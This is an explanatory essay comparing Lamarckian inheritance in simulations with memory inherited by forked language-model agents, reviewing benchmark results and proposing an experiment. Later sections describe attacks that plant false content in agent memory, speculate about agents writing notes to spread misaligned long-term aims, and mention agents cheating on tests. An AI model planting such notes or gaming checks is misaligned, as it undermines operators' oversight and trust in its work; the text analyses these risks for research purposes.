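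How long each environment lasts also matters. Thomsen and Rasmussen's scrambled environment was conflicting and unpredictable, yet the Lamarckian population did best there when reproduction required the same resources from every type. An individual started life with 25 of the 50 units it needed to reproduce and gathered well under one per step, so two or three generations passed between changes. Offspring therefore had time to use their parents' learning before it went out of date.

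The note that salaries are in pence becomes harmful if a fork works for a client whose file stores them in pounds, because the fork will pay everyone a hundredth of what they are owed. The equivalent of the sensor is anything that shows the fork which case it is in, such as a column heading that names the unit. The robots needed several generations to combine an inherited skill with a new sensor, but an agent can write the condition into the note, as in "For this client, salaries are in pence; check the heading for any other." To do so, the agent must know that the condition matters when it writes the note, and an agent that has worked for only one client may not.

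### Comparing inherited learning with random change

Inherited learning and random mutation both change what offspring start with. To test whether the content of the learning matters, Wu and colleagues compared offspring that inherited what their parents had learned with offspring that inherited random changes of the same size.

Wu and colleagues simulated individuals on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where they could rest, harvest food or divide. Each individual had a table of its preferences for each action in 128 situations. It adjusted these preferences as it lived, and the changes could pass to its offspring. A population counted as established when it filled at least 95% of the grid for five samples in a row. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, for up to 20,000 rounds.

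In one experiment, each population could make 512 inherited changes. All 20 populations that inherited real learning became established. When the program instead scattered random changes over the whole table, either none or two of the 20 did, depending on how it made the changes. This difference is weaker evidence for inherited learning than it appears, because about a quarter of the random change, measured by its squared size, fell on situations that could never arise and so had no effect.

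Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter control. It changed preferences only in the situations where the parent had learned something, and by the same amount as the learning had, but in random directions. With this control, 18 of the 20 populations became established. Counting each failure as 20,000 rounds, establishment took 7,160 rounds on average, compared with 2,290 for populations that inherited real learning. In this test, inheriting what the parents had learned mainly sped up establishment, and most of the apparent difference in success rates came from the choice of control.

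A similar test for agents would compare forks that inherit real notes with forks that inherit notes of the same length on the same topics but with the wrong advice. Forks with no notes are a weaker control, because real notes may help just by showing that the database is worth checking.

All these individuals kept learning during their lives by the same rule, with no separate penalty for learning. Wu and colleagues also varied how fast newborns learned. At the usual speed, erasing the newborns' inherited preferences delayed establishment by 15,800 rounds on average. When newborns gave each new experience four times as much weight, the delay was only 400 rounds. In this ecology, inheritance helped largely because newborns didn't have to relearn the same things, so the benefit almost disappeared when learning was quick. By the same reasoning, a note that saves a fork an hour of failed tests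 helps much more than one that records what the fork could find by opening a file.

The limit on inherited changes could reverse the result. In one setting without a limit, populations that inherited real learning became established in 660 rounds, compared with 1,520 for the random control. With a limit of 1,024 changes, only five of the 20 learning populations became established, while all 20 random ones did. A follow-up that also restricted the size of changes showed why the limit affected the learning populations more. They reproduced faster, so they reached the limit by about round 134, while the random ones took until round 724. Once a population reached the limit, its offspring could inherit only what it had learned early on.

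Stopping both kinds of population at round 750 restored the advantage of real learning, but by then the learning populations had made more than three times as many changes. Wu and colleagues then equalised the number and size of changes and released them gradually instead of all at once. The learning populations filled more of the grid on average, but none became established. These results come from one simple simulator, and nobody has yet reproduced them with an independent program.

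Agents face similar limits. Claude Code loads only the first part of an agent's main memory file, so a busy agent could fill that space with lessons from its first week and leave no room for better ones. The result of comparing two groups of agents could depend on whether they had the same number of notes or the same amount of time to write them.

### When offspring inherit noise

A parent may also pass on changes that are not lessons. Shiju, Arras and colleagues studied this in *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* (2025), using the melody of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". Their system used DNA as the genotype and music as the phenotype. Its 256 four-letter DNA words encoded 64 combinations of pitch and duration, with four words for each combination. A program could turn the DNA into music and write the music back as DNA, so a change in the music became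 hereditary.

The simulation covered 20 generations under six patterns of mutation, with ten runs of each. When one DNA change per generation altered a note, 20 changes had accumulated by the end. Adding one change per generation in the music raised the total to 40. Replacing one DNA word with another for the same note had no lasting effect, because the program chose among that note's four words at random whenever it translated the music back into DNA.

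Shiju and colleagues conclude that one-way inheritance is superior because it gives errors fewer opportunities to arise, and that a Lamarckian system early in the history of life would probably not have lasted long. This goes further than the experiment supports. The doubling follows from the design, which allowed one change per generation under one-way inheritance and two under Lamarckian inheritance. More importantly, the evolving music involved no learning, so there was no effort of learning to equalise and no benefit to weigh against the extra errors. The experiment measures what happens when offspring inherit noise, which is only one part of Lamarckian inheritance.

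In a separate experiment, the researchers played the melody through loudspeakers in a noisy room, recorded it, and repeated this to make five increasingly distorted versions. A panel of 12 volunteers voted for the version they liked best or disliked least, and the winner became the parent of the next round. Over four rounds, the panel consistently chose the least altered version. Selection can therefore remove inherited noise, at least when the judges can recognise a mistake.

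A fork that receives an exact copy of its parent's notes avoids this problem, because nothing has to translate the notes back from the parent's behaviour. The risk is greater if each generation summarises its conversation and passes on only the summary. "Salaries are in pence for this client" might become "salaries are in pence", and the next agent could not tell that a condition was missing. Shiju and colleagues suggest that a system that writes data back into DNA should use the previous generation's DNA as a guide. For an agent, this would mean keeping the original notes and correcting them line by line instead of summarising the previous summary.

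## What inherited memory does for language-model agents

The robots in those simulations inherited connection strengths, which took effect automatically, but a language-model agent inherits text that it has to find, interpret and decide to follow. Researchers have tested the effect of this text by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Good memory usually helps, often by several percentage points, but agents have also done worse with memory they wrote themselves than with none.

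Few of these experiments involve forking. In most, an agent works through a series of tasks, and each new run receives some of what earlier runs stored. Such a run is much like a fork that inherits its parent's notes but not its conversation.

### Voyager and learning across generations

An early example is Voyager (2023), an agent that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft. When it worked out how to do something, it stored the method as a program it could reuse. The skills were code outside the model's weights, so they could outlast the run that produced them.

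In 2024, researchers from the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind studied learning across generations of agents. According to The Decoder's *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, the agents learned by reinforcement learning and were not language models. In one task, an agent had to find a short route between cities while seeing only a small part of its surroundings. Each generation could watch the previous one attempt the task and then practise for itself.

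These agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, so extra practice does not explain the advantage. But the new agents learned by watching, which is closer to being taught than to copying a memory. Teachers that were too reliable or too unreliable during training could hold back later generations, because the agents needed a balance between learning from others and discovering things themselves.

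### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison using current kinds of agent, tested skills written by people. It covered 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, and automatic tests marked the results. The skills gave guidance on a kind of task, not the answer to a particular one.

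Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Strong models benefited too. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 46.8% to 66.5%.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the model's training included little of the relevant procedure. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained about 10. This somewhat supports passing on a selection of skills instead of everything, although the tasks with many skills may have differed in other ways.

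Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. A first session wrote them, and a second, separate session used them.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. The size of the loss is uncertain, because *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on the same benchmark.

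Li and colleagues examined 12 runs to find out why. In 10 of them, all with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In another, Claude Code spent the run writing a skill and never delivered the result. On a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill wrongly gave the measurements as millimetres. The agent ran the attached script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill for the same task included a warning against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres.

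The clearest success of a self-written skill was not really learning either, because the skill was closer to an answer sheet than to something reusable. The agent had written it in the environment where the task would take place, and it listed the exact parts of the program that the test would check.

These results are weaker evidence about inheritance than they seem, because the agents in the first session were told not to solve the task. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote the skills after seeing the task and used them immediately, so the skills were not lessons from earlier work. Unlike the payroll agent, Li and colleagues' agents wrote advice about work they had not done, so it is not surprising that much of it was bad.

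A fork that inherits a large skill library also has to choose from it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to pick the right skills from among irrelevant ones or search for them in a collection of 34,000. Performance fell as the choice became harder. When the collection did not include the human-written skills for the task, agents did little better than with no skills.

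### Lessons from past attempts

Other experiments are closer to the payroll case, because the agents write their lessons after attempting tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory that works in a loop:

1. The software searches the memory for lessons relevant to the new task and adds them to the model's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
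4. A model writes short lessons from the attempt, whether it was a success or a failure, and the software stores them.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this with three models on nearly 700 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. They compared it with using no memory and with Synapse, an earlier system that stores records of past attempts without drawing lessons from them.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts per task |
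| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

The memory started empty, so these averages include early tasks, when the agent had few lessons to use. A fork made at the end of the series would start with all of them.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a similar result on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating simulated applications such as email. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, attempted the tasks, drew lessons from the attempts and organised those lessons, so the knowledge could not have come from a more capable model. Without memory, the agent scored 42.4% on average. The paper reports that learning from the results of its own commands raised the agent's accuracy by up to 17.1%, even when it was not given the right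 answers.

"Agentic Context Engineering" describes a system that stores each lesson as a separate item and adds new ones without rewriting the rest. This design was a response to problems that arose when a model rewrote its whole memory after every task. In one case, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no memory. A lineage of forks that passed on only a rewritten summary could lose most of what it had learned in one generation.

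### Stored rules and stored records

*ReasoningBank* measured the agent's success on the same series of tasks it learned from. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) used a stricter test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They let agents learn over ten rounds, froze the memory after each round and tested the agents on tasks they had not learned from. They tested three models on three sets of text-based tasks, which involved household chores, online shopping and school science, and ran each of the nine combinations three times.

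| Memory | Average success |
| :- | :- |
| None | 40.6% |
| Rules drawn from past runs | 49.0% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Both rules and records | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

The last design, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, stores what happened in each run but no conclusions. When a new task arrives, the software finds similar past runs. It either shows them to the agent directly or has the model use them to write advice for that task, and discards the advice afterwards.

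Rules did worse than records in seven of the nine combinations. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, lessons beat Synapse's records with all three models. The two experiments used different tasks, models and ways of writing lessons, so either result could be specific to its setting. Wang and colleagues' agents also wrote new rules over ten rounds, which gave mistakes more time to accumulate and may explain part of the difference.

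The effect of inherited rules also depended heavily on the model. ExpeL, an earlier method that draws general rules from past runs, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0%. It lowered the success rate of Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model on these tasks, from 29.3% to 7.2%. An operator can't assume a memory format that helps one model will help another.

The conversation a fork inherits records what happened, while the notes are mostly conclusions. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an operator should keep the conversation even if the notes are good, so that later agents can draw different conclusions from it. The results do not show that a fork should start with the whole conversation. The agents in the study normally saw at most five past runs, chosen for similarity to the task, and showing ten instead reduced Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on household tasks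 from 96.0% to 91.3%.

### Content and computation

An agent with memory may do better because the memory is informative, or because the system uses more computation. The system reads more text, makes extra model calls to write lessons, and sometimes attempts a task more than once.

In *ReasoningBank*, agents with memory needed fewer steps per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 7.4 steps instead of 8.8. Memory added 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points for the three models, and making five attempts per task added another 2.4 to 3.0 points. These figures suggest that most of the gain did not come from extra computation, but they aren't conclusive. The step count leaves out the calls that judge each attempt and write the lessons. The extra attempts also gave the agent more to learn from, so they changed its memory as well as the amount of computation.

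Wang and colleagues counted the model calls made on each test task, including those that wrote temporary advice. When their figures are averaged over the nine combinations, Anti-Persistence, the most successful design, made 9.3 calls per task, slightly fewer than stored records (9.5) and stored rules (10.2). But a call that includes five old records uses more tokens than one without them, and the figures do not cover the agent with no memory or the ten rounds of learning.

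The best evidence on how a skill's content affects performance comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld. Both skills in a pair covered the same kind of problem, but one gave a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks and succeeded on 40% of them with the correct skills, 20% with the incorrect skills and 23% with no skills.

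Both sets gave the agent something to read on the right topic, so the 20-point difference between them must come mainly from whether the advice was correct. Wu and colleagues' simulations showed that this kind of control is necessary. With only 30 tasks, 20 points is six tasks, and the difference between incorrect skills and no skills is about one task, which could easily be chance.

In the experiment, Qwen also benefited from correct skills that GPT-5.5 had written, though this may be because GPT-5.5 knew more about the tasks. A test of how well notes transfer between models would compare these skills with equally accurate ones that Qwen had written for itself.

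There is less evidence on memory passed to newly created agents. Koch compared the first responses of Claude Code agents on five tasks, with and without a briefing from earlier sessions. The briefed agents averaged 9.6 out of 15 and the others 7.2. On a question about preparing a program for an app store, the briefing raised the score from 3 to 10. On a question about cloud services, the briefed agent scored 10 and the other 12. Koch describes these as case studies, since five tasks are too few for statistical significance and another Anthropic model scored the responses. The agents without a briefing might have caught up if the conversations had continued.

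### Inherited errors

Agents copy bad examples as well as good ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the software showed the agent one to four similar past tasks as examples, along with the answers it had given.

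The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. It helps when the old answer was right, but the agent also tends to repeat the error in a wrong answer, and the software may then store the new answer as another example.

They compared four rules for deciding what to store, starting from the same 100 or 180 examples.

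| What the software added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run did worse than storing nothing new, though for network attacks the difference was negligible. Storing only correct runs did best for all three agents. A full fork inherits the record of all its parent's runs, so it resembles an agent that stores every run more than one that stores only correct runs.

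The result in the fourth row is hard to achieve in practice because it relied on correct answers that the researchers already had. The payroll operator might get something similar if staff complain when their pay is wrong. Where nobody can check the results, the operator would have to rely on a model's approval, which nearly doubled accuracy on health records but did worse than a fixed memory on driving.

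Wang and colleagues describe how an error can survive after someone deletes it. Suppose the payroll agent follows its false note about the cache folder for a month, and its logs show the tests passing after it deletes the folder. The operator notices the mistake and removes the note. A new agent reads the logs to see how the tests work, finds that the earlier agent deleted the folder before every successful run, and writes the same rule again.

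They divide the chance of this into three parts:

```
chance of storing a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor = q × α × η
```

Here q is the chance that the records used to write a new rule include a run whose agent had a faulty rule in its prompt, α is the chance that the new rule is then also faulty, and η is the chance that the software then stores it. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5 (invented numbers), one new rule in ten is both faulty and stored after such a run. A reviewer who lowered η to 0.1 would reduce that to one in fifty. The old rule did not necessarily cause the new fault, because an agent may make the same mistake independently.

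Wang and colleagues looked for the pattern in their own logs. They labelled a rule faulty if runs that retrieved it scored at least five points lower than runs that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a faulty ancestor were more often faulty, by up to 55 percentage points. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because an unusually hard kind of task could make both the old rule and the new one look faulty.

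In one test, having GPT-5.5 review each new rule before it was stored raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A generally sound rule can still be less useful than advice written for the specific task.

### Private data and planted content

An attacker can also put false or harmful text into an agent's memory. Lin and colleagues tested 40 such attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that modify themselves, and report that the planted content persisted in all 40 cases. The attacks targeted privacy and the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The survey also reports that a security scanner blocked one of the 40. This is hard to reconcile with all 40 persisting, unless the blocked content got in by another route.

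Lin and colleagues call the passing on of acquired weaknesses "Lamarckian propagation". In a single line of full forks, such content needs no selection to persist as long as nobody changes the memory, because the software copies a planted falsehood as accurately as a useful lesson. But people and agents can edit the memory. If there is a 5% chance in each generation that someone deletes a given note, the note has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations (0.95^20).

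A note that persists in one lineage may still not spread through the population. Suppose that one of a hundred agents has the planted note, and that the operator repeatedly replaces all hundred with copies of agents chosen at random. If nobody deletes the note, there is a 1% chance that every agent will eventually have it and a 99% chance that it will disappear. To spread reliably, it has to make its carriers more likely to be copied or get into a file that all the agents share. The shared file is the more serious risk, because one change to it can reach every agent at once.

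Selection can remove only some harmful notes. If the operator copies successful agents, a planted instruction that makes an agent fail its tasks will become rarer. A customer's home address in the notes has no effect on success, so selection doesn't remove it. A falsehood does damage only when an agent acts on it, but ignoring the address doesn't help much because anyone who can read the file can still see it.

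Lin and colleagues describe changes to text as reversible, unlike changes to weights, which nobody can undo precisely. That fits poorly with their broader claim that self-modification makes attacks permanent. Hermes accepted planted content and kept it, but this result doesn't show that an operator who looked for the content could not remove it. Removal would still take more than deleting the original note, because forks may have copied the content into their conversations, scripts and later notes.

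### Whether misaligned aims could spread through memory

Some AI safety researchers worry that memory could spread misaligned aims, which developers did not intend and would not accept. An agent might behave well in nearly all its work but occasionally form a long-term aim, perhaps during an unusually ambitious project. It could then write a note encouraging later agents to share that aim. Unlike most aims, one that depends on what happens after the current task gives the agent a reason to write such a note. These notes might therefore become common even if such aims rarely form, and tests before release would miss them because the notes would not yet exist.

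One objection is that selection on text memories is likely to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights over many rounds and can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. A note doesn't change the weights, and it is hard to write one that makes a well-behaved model scheme against its developers. Selection for patience is also slow. If a note helps only after six months, selection has few rounds in which to favour it, and notes with quicker benefits will displace it. On this view, a model that finishes training without such aims probably won't acquire them from its notes, and faults already seen in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests, are more likely to spread.

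People who worry about this accept that good training lowers the risk but don't think it eliminates it. They argue that an agent in use works on projects that continue after the current task, so long-term aims come more naturally there than in a training exercise that disappears when it ends. They also regard the risk as speculative and know of no clear example. Both sides expect the risk to grow if future memories take a form that people cannot read.

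For agents with text memories, the objection seems stronger. In the experiments above, agents repeated wrong units, wrong answers and bad rules, which is the kind of fault the objection predicts. However, none of the experiments tested for misaligned aims. The operator can also start a fresh instance without the memory and have it read the notes for signs of trouble, a safeguard that has no equivalent in training.

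### An experiment on forks

None of these studies compares full forks with copies that differ only in what they inherit. The payroll agent could serve as the parent in such an experiment. It would first work through a set of practice tasks, keeping its conversation, notes and scripts. The experimenters would then freeze its memory and create four groups with the same weights, system prompt and tools:

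- Full forks would receive the whole memory.
- Forks without memory (in other words, fresh instances) would receive none of it and would work in clean folders.
- Fresh instances with edited notes would receive the parent's notes after a reviewer had removed false and private lines and added missing conditions.
- A control group would receive notes of the same length and on the same topics as the edited ones, but with wrong advice.

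Comparing the first two groups would measure the total effect of inheriting memory. Comparing the last two would show how much depends on whether the notes are right. If the edited notes beat the full memory, the reason could be either the editing or the missing conversation, so adding a fifth group with unedited notes would be useful.

Every copy would attempt old and new kinds of task. The old kind would resemble the parent's practice tasks without repeating any of them, because a copy could solve a repeated task by recalling the answer. The new kind would include some tasks where the parent's lessons still hold and some where a lesson has become harmful, for example because a client's file stores salaries in pounds. De Bruin and colleagues' results with robots suggest dividing the harmful cases further by whether the file has a heading that names the unit.

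The groups should also have equal budgets, in money instead of steps or calls, so that reading a long inherited conversation counts as a cost. A fork without memory could use what it saves on reading to make a second attempt. The parent's learning and the reviewer's time also cost something, but an operator pays for them once and can use the result many times:

```
forks needed to break even = (cost of learning + cost of editing) / saving per fork
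```

If learning costs $30, editing costs $10 and inheritance saves $0.50 per fork, the savings cover the initial costs after 80 forks. The experimenters should therefore report the results both with and without these costs.

The experiment would need far more than 30 tasks. If agents without memory succeed 40% of the time and full forks 48%, which is about the gain that Gemini 2.5 Flash got from ReasoningBank, each group needs about 600 independent attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving every group the same tasks would probably reduce that number. The experimenters would also have to repeat the practice stage with several parents, because with only one, a single lucky or mistaken note could decide the result.

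Every parent would leave the same number of forks, so selection could not contribute to the difference, and the experiment would measure the transmission term of the Price equation directly. The experimenters could then fork the forks for several generations, letting each generation work before passing on its memory. If they also planted one harmless falsehood in each parent's notes, such as the name of a server that does not exist, they could count how many descendants still had it, how many acted on it and how many had corrected it.
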